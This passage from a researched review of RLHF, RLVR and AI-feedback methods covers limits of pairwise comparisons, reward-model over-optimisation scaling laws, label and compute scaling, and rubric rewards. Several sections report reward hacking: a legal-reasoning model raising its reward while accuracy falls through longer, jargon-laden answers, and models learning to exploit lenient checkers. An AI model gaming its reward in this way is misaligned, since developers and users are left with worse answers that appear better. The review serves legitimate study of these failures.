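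A better voting rule wouldn't solve this. If C's values were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the winner of every comparison in the example would stay the same, but A would now be the best choice, with a total of 2 against C's 1. An algorithm given only the winners can't distinguish the two cases. Telling the queries apart would help. A model that used B on query 2 and A on the other two would total 3, and it could learn to do this from comparisons alone.

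The result can also depend on which answers the developer samples. Suppose the comparisons include two near-copies of C, each very slightly worse than the last. C now beats three rivals on every query and scores 9, while A scores 8, so the Borda rule switches to C. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a general weakness of Bradley–Terry reward learning. It matters in practice because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide what counts as close.

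### The size of the loss

Zhao and colleagues' main theorem covers every algorithm that learns from comparisons alone. For any starting model, there is some objective for which

$$\frac{\text{value of the best reachable model}}{\text{value of the trained model}} \;\geq\; c\sqrt{m}$$

where m is the number of skills and c is a constant. With four times as many skills, the guaranteed worst-case gap doubles. The theorem requires queries to far outnumber both skills and internal representations.

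A simplified case with 100 skills shows how the proof works. The queries fall into ten equal groups that the model cannot tell apart, and a different skill ranks first in each group. Given these rankings, the algorithm chooses a mix of skills in which at least one of the ten top-ranked skills is used at most 10% of the time. Now suppose that this skill is worth almost 1 in the group where it ranks first, and every other skill there is worth almost 0. In the other nine groups, every skill is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model then averages at most about 0.019 per query (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01). A model that always used the neglected skill would average about 0.109, nearly six times as much.

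This proof sets the values after the algorithm has made its choice, to make that choice as bad as possible. Real preferences may not be this unfavourable, and nobody has counted the skills in a language model, so the theorem doesn't predict how much a particular chatbot loses. It shows only that comparisons cannot guarantee a good result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons recover the right order if the unobserved variation in value follows the same pattern for every option. That condition fails in the example with three strategies because A's value varies between 0 and 1 while C's stays between 0.5 and 0.9.

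The assumption of fixed skills is open to question too, and experiments would have to settle whether RLVR adds new ones. But that assumption doesn't explain the gap in the theorem, because the theorem compares the trained model with the best model that could be built from the same skills. With accurate scores instead of rankings, reinforcement learning could in theory reach that best model.

### A test with backtracking

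Zhao and colleagues think that reasoning suffers most from this problem. Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they reconsider a step and try again. This wastes time on easy questions but corrects some answers to hard ones, much as C does slightly worse on queries 1 and 3 but better on query 2.

The researchers tested whether annotators would mark backtracking down, using 50 questions from each of two test sets, MATH and LiveBench. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each question. From the correct answers, they paired one that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro then judged the pairs in place of an annotator, given either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT's labellers or a brief request to choose the better answer. The table shows how often it chose the direct answer.

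| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Brief | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest of each kind | Brief | 70% | 78% |

The preference for direct answers is clear on MATH and weak on LiveBench under the standard instructions. If all 50 LiveBench questions yielded a pair, 56% means the direct answer was chosen 28 times out of 50. Fifty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. Choosing the shortest answer of each kind reduces the effect of length but may not remove it, since backtracking takes extra words.

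A simulated annotator cannot show what people would choose. Gemini may be biased towards tidy answers, and a human expert might trust an answer more because it shows its checking. Zhao and colleagues also did not train a model on these choices, so they did not observe RLHF suppressing backtracking or lowering accuracy.

Their design also leaves out the cases where backtracking is most useful. Both answers in every pair were correct, so preferring the shorter one was often reasonable. On a hard question, an annotator who could check the result would often see a correct answer that backtracked beside a wrong one that didn't, and would choose the first. Between A and C alone, C loses on two of the three queries, but it would win most comparisons if the developer trained mainly on queries like the second. How much preference data discourages backtracking therefore depends partly on the mix of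 queries. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to reward backtracking, but this works only if the developer already knows that it helps.

### Two developers with identical data

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a related result, that no algorithm using only comparisons can always pick the model a developer would most prefer. The proof assumes nothing about skills or routing.

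The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data is identical, so any algorithm that always picks the same model from the same data will pick the wrong one for one of them. If the first prompt concerns a dangerous medical error and the second concerns wording, picking model 2 could be a serious mistake.

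This result is broader than Zhao and colleagues' theorem but doesn't quantify the loss. It also applies only if the developer must choose between the two models. If training could produce a third model that answered both prompts well, comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that such trade-offs occur in training. They followed 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher training penalty than they started with, although the average penalty fell. This is only indirect evidence, because a higher penalty on a pair of stored answers doesn't prove that the model now writes a worse answer to that prompt.

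### When disagreement reveals strength

Real judges are inconsistent, and their inconsistency may show how much better one answer is than another, which a single comparison cannot. If the Bradley–Terry assumption is right, a developer can measure this gap by asking for the same comparison many times.

In the example with three strategies, if the judge is inconsistent and the values are Bradley–Terry scores, the judge prefers A to C only 52.5% of the time on queries 1 and 3, where the gap in value is 0.1, but prefers C to A 62% of the time on query 2, where the gap is 0.5. C has the highest win rate averaged over all queries and rivals. A reward model fitted to these choices therefore correctly ranks C first, whereas one fitted to the perfect judge's choices ranks the wrong strategy first.

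Informative disagreement can also limit the damage in the worst case. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares RLHF with Nash learning when users have different tastes and each chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model. Nash learning skips the single score and trains a model to win comparisons against other models. Its worst-case ratio is about half the "sharpness" of users' choices, which measures how closely choices follow value, and no method can guarantee a better ratio. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it can be unlimited, depending on which pairs people compare. Sharper choices make all these bounds worse because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strongly they prefer an answer.

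Developers would need many repeated judgements of the same pair to use this information directly. Telling a 52.5% preference from an even split takes about 1,500 judgements of that pair, but Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair. Even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeats from any one user, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). Pooling different people's choices brings back the problem of conflicting tastes. Halpern and colleagues point out that an even split could mean nobody cares or that two halves of the population strongly disagree.

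Consistent choices are also a doubtful sign that a difference is important. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum use these examples to show that choice rates can measure how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters.

Zhao and colleagues add that the developer must know the exact relation between value and choice. They considered a judge who picks each answer with probability proportional to its value. This judge is as likely to prefer an answer worth 1 to one worth 0.5 as an answer worth 0.01 to one worth 0.005, so the choices don't reveal which query has more at stake. Here the worst-case gap grows in proportion to the number of skills, faster than its square root, partly because the theorem allows some queries to be worth much less than others.

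### Adding scores to comparisons

Scores from people would supply information that comparisons leave out, such as which answers are especially bad or how much better one answer is than another. Zhao and colleagues point to a voting method that combines complete rankings with a few numerical values and keeps the worst-case ratio below a fixed constant, however many skills there are. The number of values it needs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of skills, so going from 100 skills to 10,000 would require about four times as many. In the original voting problem, however, each voter must supply this many values. Queries take the place of voters here, so a developer would need some scores for every kind of query.

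People have trouble using scales consistently, which is one reason researchers turned to comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, raters agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. One rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that simple ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons but are poor at separating items of similar quality. Using both makes sense because comparisons can rank close answers, while scores show which differences matter.

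Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers look at more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and state how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The labellers said this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for how widely each labeller's amounts varied, then changed DPO so that the model learned the size of each preference as well as its direction.

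The first test used a problem small enough for people to judge the whole outcome. Labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and both training methods were used to infer that choice from judgements of the individual answers. The version with payments matched the labellers' choice in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the version with payments was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%.

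A test with full training on the payment data gave smaller gains. Both versions matched the labellers' choices on about 51% of new pairs. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by the stated payments, the version with payments reached 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sorted the pairs by whether the answers differed in substance or style. The version with payments did slightly better on substance (47.2% against 44.8%), but ordinary DPO did better on style (66.7% against 55.6%). This suggests that preference tuning emphasizes style partly because it counts every win equally, and that developers could reduce this emphasis by changing what they ask annotators. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one small model and the labellers never had to pay the amounts they named.

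Some developers already collect part of this information. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes methods in which annotators mark an answer as slightly or significantly better, and the reward model is trained to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the difference is significant. Meta did this for Llama 2, so the theorems about pure rankings don't apply directly to its data. But the stakes may be very different when annotators choose "significantly better" for a poem and for a medical question, and the grade doesn't show how to trade one against the other.

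## Scaling experiments: more labels, larger reward models, longer training

If scarce human judgement limits RLHF, a developer with more comparisons should get a better language model. Testing this directly would be expensive, because people would have to label the training data and then judge the model's answers throughout training. Most researchers have therefore used another reward model in place of the people. Experiments on RLVR don't need human judges, because the model's answers can be checked against known ones to see whether it has improved.

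### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that much later work copies. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against these smaller models. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track quality, as measured by the gold model, throughout training.

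Both scores rose at first. Later the smaller reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here d is the distance the language model has moved from its starting behaviour. α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it. The curve peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and two values of β, all chosen for illustration. Rewards are in standard deviations of the gold score, and the starting model scores 0.

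| Distance d | KL | True reward, β = 0.4 | True reward, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 | 2.81 |

With β at 0.4, quality peaks at a distance of about 4.5. By about 12 the model is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak out to about 10 and makes it 73% higher. Larger reward models had this kind of effect in the experiments, because β fell smoothly as the reward model grew while α hardly changed.

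Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that standard RLHF may miss the best possible model even with unlimited data. Random noise alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because under simple assumptions noise wastes part of the training effort but true quality still rises whenever the score does.

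With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it. Gao and colleagues did not find as clean a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of model size.

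The formula also suggests why developers such as Meta kept buying fresh comparisons during training. Suppose a developer covers a distance of 8 in four rounds of 2, training a new reward model on new labels before each round. With β at 0.4, each round adds 1.45, for a total of 5.78, compared with 1.35 for a single run of 8. This assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the gain shrinks with each round.

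A KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from that model the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping training early and was not a substitute for better labels. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model is much easier to imitate than a group of people. Its labels never contradict each other, and it has the same GPT-3 architecture as the reward models trained on those labels, so they may miss the same flaws. The experiment also leaves out cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. With human labels, over-optimisation could therefore start sooner than in these curves.

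Accuracy can start to fall very early in training while the reward rises, even when the true answers are known. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, and KL was still below 0.01. By the end of the run, the model's answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. This was one run on a narrow task, but it shows that a small KL doesn't rule out this problem.

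### Diminishing returns from labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for data. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the developer allows. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can do no more than identify the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log n. A limit on KL restricts the gain in a similar way. Whichever limit is tighter decides the result, so more labels are useless to a developer who barely lets the model change, and a larger KL allowance is useless (or harmful) without more labels.

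The benefit of adding labels therefore shrinks quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by 40%. Raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest quality reached, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57%. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

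This is good evidence that buying many more labels of the same kind brings small gains, but weaker evidence about buying different kinds of labels. The theory assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, which rules out collecting comparisons on the newest model's answers. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a language model or use human judges, and they list both as next steps.

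### More rollouts and larger reward models

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 language models with up to 200 billion parameters. They varied the size of the reward model and the number of answers the language model wrote per prompt during training. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter language model. The average also includes two further tests, GSM8K and MMLU.

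| Training | MATH | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 50.7 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 53.5 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 53.0 |
| 32B reward model, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model raised the average score by 1.2 points when the language model wrote four answers per prompt. Going from 4 to 16 answers with that reward model added only 0.1 points. Longer training, with more than 200,000 prompts available, raised the reward steadily, but most test scores improved early and then levelled off.

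Larger language models gained less from the 32-billion-parameter reward model, with an average improvement on reasoning tests of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. This suggests that a developer needs to improve the reward model along with the language model. It doesn't prove that RLHF stops working at scale, because a better starting model has less to gain from the same reward model.

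Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less well than pretraining. But they trained their reward models on a mixture of preferences and correctness labels, with about 60% of the data coming from mathematics and code, so most of the evidence concerns learned reward models in general rather than human preferences. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese, the smaller reward model gave better results, and scores dropped markedly at 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model fitted noise in the preference labels.

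A lack of labels can't fully explain the plateau either. Scores on the reasoning tests rose much more when the reward model picked the best of several answers than when the language model trained against the same reward model. This means the reward model could recognise better answers than the language model learned to give.

The choice of prompts also matters. Reward models that judge mathematics improved more with labelled answers to new questions than with the same number of extra answers to old ones. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered the language model's performance. The paper suggests that good prompts are scarce, which is a separate problem from the shortage of human judges.

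A reward model that is more accurate on held-out comparisons, the usual check, doesn't always produce a better language model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on creative writing with reward models that give their verdicts in words, some immediately and others after reasoning. The reasoning versions were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the language model reached higher peak performance when trained against the version that answered immediately.

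In one setting, the reward models and the language model each had 4 billion parameters. Quality on a chess-style rating peaked at 961 with the direct reward model. With the reasoning one, it peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. Size did help the direct versions, even when the reward model was already larger than the language model. But Raychev and colleagues also trained the direct and reasoning versions differently, so reasoning may not have caused the worse results. The final judge was another model, trained on Reddit votes, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

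### Fifteen million forum votes

Forums collect human judgements for free. In *WorldPM*, a project by Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired replies to the same post and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and the StackExchange pairs produced the best ones. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone worked about as well, even for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer in general conversation.

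They then collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs, roughly ten times as many comparisons as Meta gathered for Llama 2, and trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. During training they measured each model's error on three groups of tests.

| Group | Example | Effect of more forum data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a factual error inserted into a good answer | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
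| Objective | Telling a correct mathematics solution from a wrong one | None at 1.5B, mixed at 7B, steady improvement at 72B |
| Subjective | Predicting which answer a Chatbot Arena visitor chose | Error soon levelled off or rose at all three sizes |

More preference data can teach a reward model to recognise correct answers, provided the model is large enough. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on simple programming and following instructions, but got worse on harder programming and science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six objective tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences contain information only about style.

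Wang, Lin and colleagues think style explains why results on subjective tests stayed flat. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. On held-out forum pairs, it was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose on the second, so the model relied less on length. If the people or AI models that judged the answers in a subjective test favour long, heavily formatted ones, a reward model that has lost this bias will agree with them less often.

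To check this explanation, they adjusted the test results for length, lists, headings and bold text. The adjustment made a large difference on the two subjective tests labelled by Chatbot Arena visitors and by GPT-4. The gap between adjusted and unadjusted results widened with more training, as it should if the explanation is right. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model also beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the tests with human labels.

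But style can be at most part of the explanation, because more forum data brought no improvement on subjective tests even after the adjustment. Wang, Lin and colleagues call this an open question. The third subjective test, HelpSteer2, used trained annotators with written guidelines. Its results barely changed with the adjustment and didn't improve with more data. StackExchange voters may have different preferences from chatbot users, and disagreement among users limits how well any model can predict their choices.

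Another experiment suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum training beforehand. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, after the adjustment for style.

| Preference dataset | Without forum training | With forum training |
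|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs) | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000 pairs) | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Training on fifteen million forum pairs added at most two points. A reward model trained on the 800,000 RLHFlow pairs without any forum data did better than one trained on both the forum pairs and the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. The RLHFlow and HelpSteer2 datasets also differ in content and quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Still, it shows that a reward model can get better at predicting subjective choices, and that the flat curves apply to forum votes rather than to human preferences in general.

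The forum training also helped when Qwen used the reward model for reinforcement learning. On the company's own tests, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 78.1 instead of 73.5 for creative writing and 64.5 instead of 56.6 for code. These tests follow a method that uses an AI model as the judge, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded that programs and reference answers can now provide most of the reward for objective tasks, but subjective tasks still need reward models. For subjective tasks, they expect better annotation methods to help more than additional forum data would.

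### Longer training with checkable rewards

For RLVR, the most detailed scaling study is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve as computing time, C, increased:

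$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000.

The fitted ceiling for that run was 64.5% of attempts correct. The published values of C_mid (10,909 GPU-hours) and B (1.70) imply that the model had made 80% of its possible gain by 25,000 GPU-hours, 93% by 50,000 and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore used as much compute as the first but produced about a twentieth of the total gain, which shows that checkable rewards have sharply diminishing returns too.

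However, developers can raise the ceiling without any human judgement. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the training method. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5%, a gain slightly larger than the two-point margin of error. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some other training methods broke down before performance levelled off.

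The estimated ceiling depends on the choice of curve. When a power law, another common formula, was fitted to the same first half of the run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were too short to determine a ceiling, so the analysis used a line in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, later than most projects can reach. In its experiments, both curves fitted well and gave reliable predictions for mathematics up to twice the compute already used, but predictions for code and planning were less reliable.

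How developers divide the compute also matters. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best number of attempts per problem. The best number rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In some runs it reached 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further gain. Extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already solve on easy problems, and helped it find rare correct solutions on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues think a limit is inevitable while the starting model and the set of problems stay the same.

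Hou and colleagues got most of the benefit of extra answers with four per prompt. The results probably differ because a good checker provides new information about each attempt, whereas a reward model repeats the same errors however many answers it scores. But the two studies used different models, tasks and batch sizes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. None of these experiments trained the same model with the same amount of compute on both kinds of reward.

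Reliable checkers and reward models differ more clearly after the plateau. A reliable checker's score is the quantity the developer wants, so extra training mostly wastes compute. Extra training against a reward model can make the answers worse, which is why DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of R1's training. However, the RLVR curves measure success only on problems much like those in training. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches kept improving on such problems after their scores on outside tests had stalled.

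### When the checker is wrong

RLVR loses this advantage when the checker accepts wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines this in a controlled experiment where some of the model's wrong answers pass the check. When such answers started at a 50% share, training raised the share of answers that passed but lowered the share that were correct. When they started at 10%, both shares rose throughout the period measured. A flawed checker can therefore still be useful if few of the model's initial answers exploit the flaw.

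A checker's error rate alone doesn't predict how much its errors will harm training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) coped with checker errors of up to 20%, while others found that it amplified them. Training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others, so a trick that works on many problems can spread. In the paper's experiments, two corrections to a checker removed the same number of errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of error, a checker that is too lenient does more harm than one that is too strict. To keep training useful for longer, a developer has to find the wrong answers that a model can easily learn to repeat.

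## Comparisons of human labels with AI judges, rubrics and user signals

Developers who run short of human judgements can have another AI model compare answers or mark them against a checklist, build comparisons from web text, or record how users react. Each of these methods is cheaper than paying annotators and can supply far more judgements, but developers still need a trusted standard to check whether those judgements are right.

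### Training on an AI judge's choices

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model replaces the human judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic to make an assistant harmless without any human labels for harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022).

They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to provoke harmful answers, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The team then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers.

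Next, the fine-tuned model generated two answers, A and B, to each provocative request. A judge model received the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label, so a close call could count as 60/40 instead of a win for one answer. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

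Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, but the test favoured the AI labels. The workers who supplied the human labels had tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while those who judged the finished models had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objection. The model trained on human labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. Changing the standard is easier with an AI judge, because a developer can rewrite a principle and have the judge relabel every pair instead of paying people to do it.

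The project still used a lot of human judgement. People wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests and made all the helpfulness comparisons, and the team needed about 18,000 more human comparisons to judge which versions of its models were better. Too much training led to over-optimisation here too, and the model became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative requests.

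Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels more directly. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 using reward models fitted either to human labels or to labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. People then judged the answers.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
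| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, helpfulness | 67.8% | 76.0% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the model trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so they had no clear preference. Yet the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. Raychev and colleagues later also found that more accurate reward models often produced language models that wrote worse. AI labels can evidently reflect human preferences less accurately and still train an equally good model, at least on short tasks like these. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling at 2023 prices.

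### How often AI judges agree with people

The AI judge in that study matched human choices on 78% of pairs of summaries, while people agreed with each other on 73–77%. These figures aren't comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are easier. On dialogue, where they didn't apply this filter, the judge with the best instructions matched human choices on 69% of pairs for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

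Smaller judges were much worse. The smallest agreed with people on 62.7% of the summaries, and when Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, it chose the same position again 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest judge. They reduced this position bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Recent agreement rates are in a similar range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and AI models together to curate preference data, tested its reward models against human judgements. Agreement ranged from 71.0% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 81.2% for one with 8 billion. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared three AI judgements with those of four human annotators on each of 100 pairs of grammar corrections. When the annotators reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time if the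 AI judgements were unanimous and 57.9% of the time if they were split. Discarding split AI judgements therefore seems to improve agreement, though each percentage comes from at most 50 pairs.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same pairs. An 80% match is excellent if two people agree 75% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report this figure in their methods.

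Random mistakes matter less as labels accumulate, but a consistent bias remains. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as the difference between the AI judge's probability of choosing an answer and people's. Suppose people choose the shorter of two answers 55% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 45% of the time. A million AI labels would give a very precise estimate of the judge's rate, but they wouldn't show that the rate for people is 55%.

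Measuring how often AI labels agree with human ones takes human judgements, but far fewer than training does. A random sample of 1,000 can measure an 80% agreement rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many AI labels the developer has. But a high overall agreement rate can hide serious errors on a small class of requests, such as medical emergencies. Checking each class separately takes more people, and often experts.

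### Checklists as rewards

Developers first built AI judges to replace human comparisons and later, as Lambert describes, used them to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. One way is to give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for one particular request. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

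$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this becomes RLVR.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The checklist has two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending the safe dose, which were weighted 1.0 each in the experiments. It also has three important criteria (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and a pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose, which is what the question asked for, still scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or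 81%.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data supplier Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Their best method gave the judge a full checklist of criteria and asked for one overall rating. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on 1-to-10 ratings given without a checklist. They also ran a smaller experiment comparing sources for the checklist.

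| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
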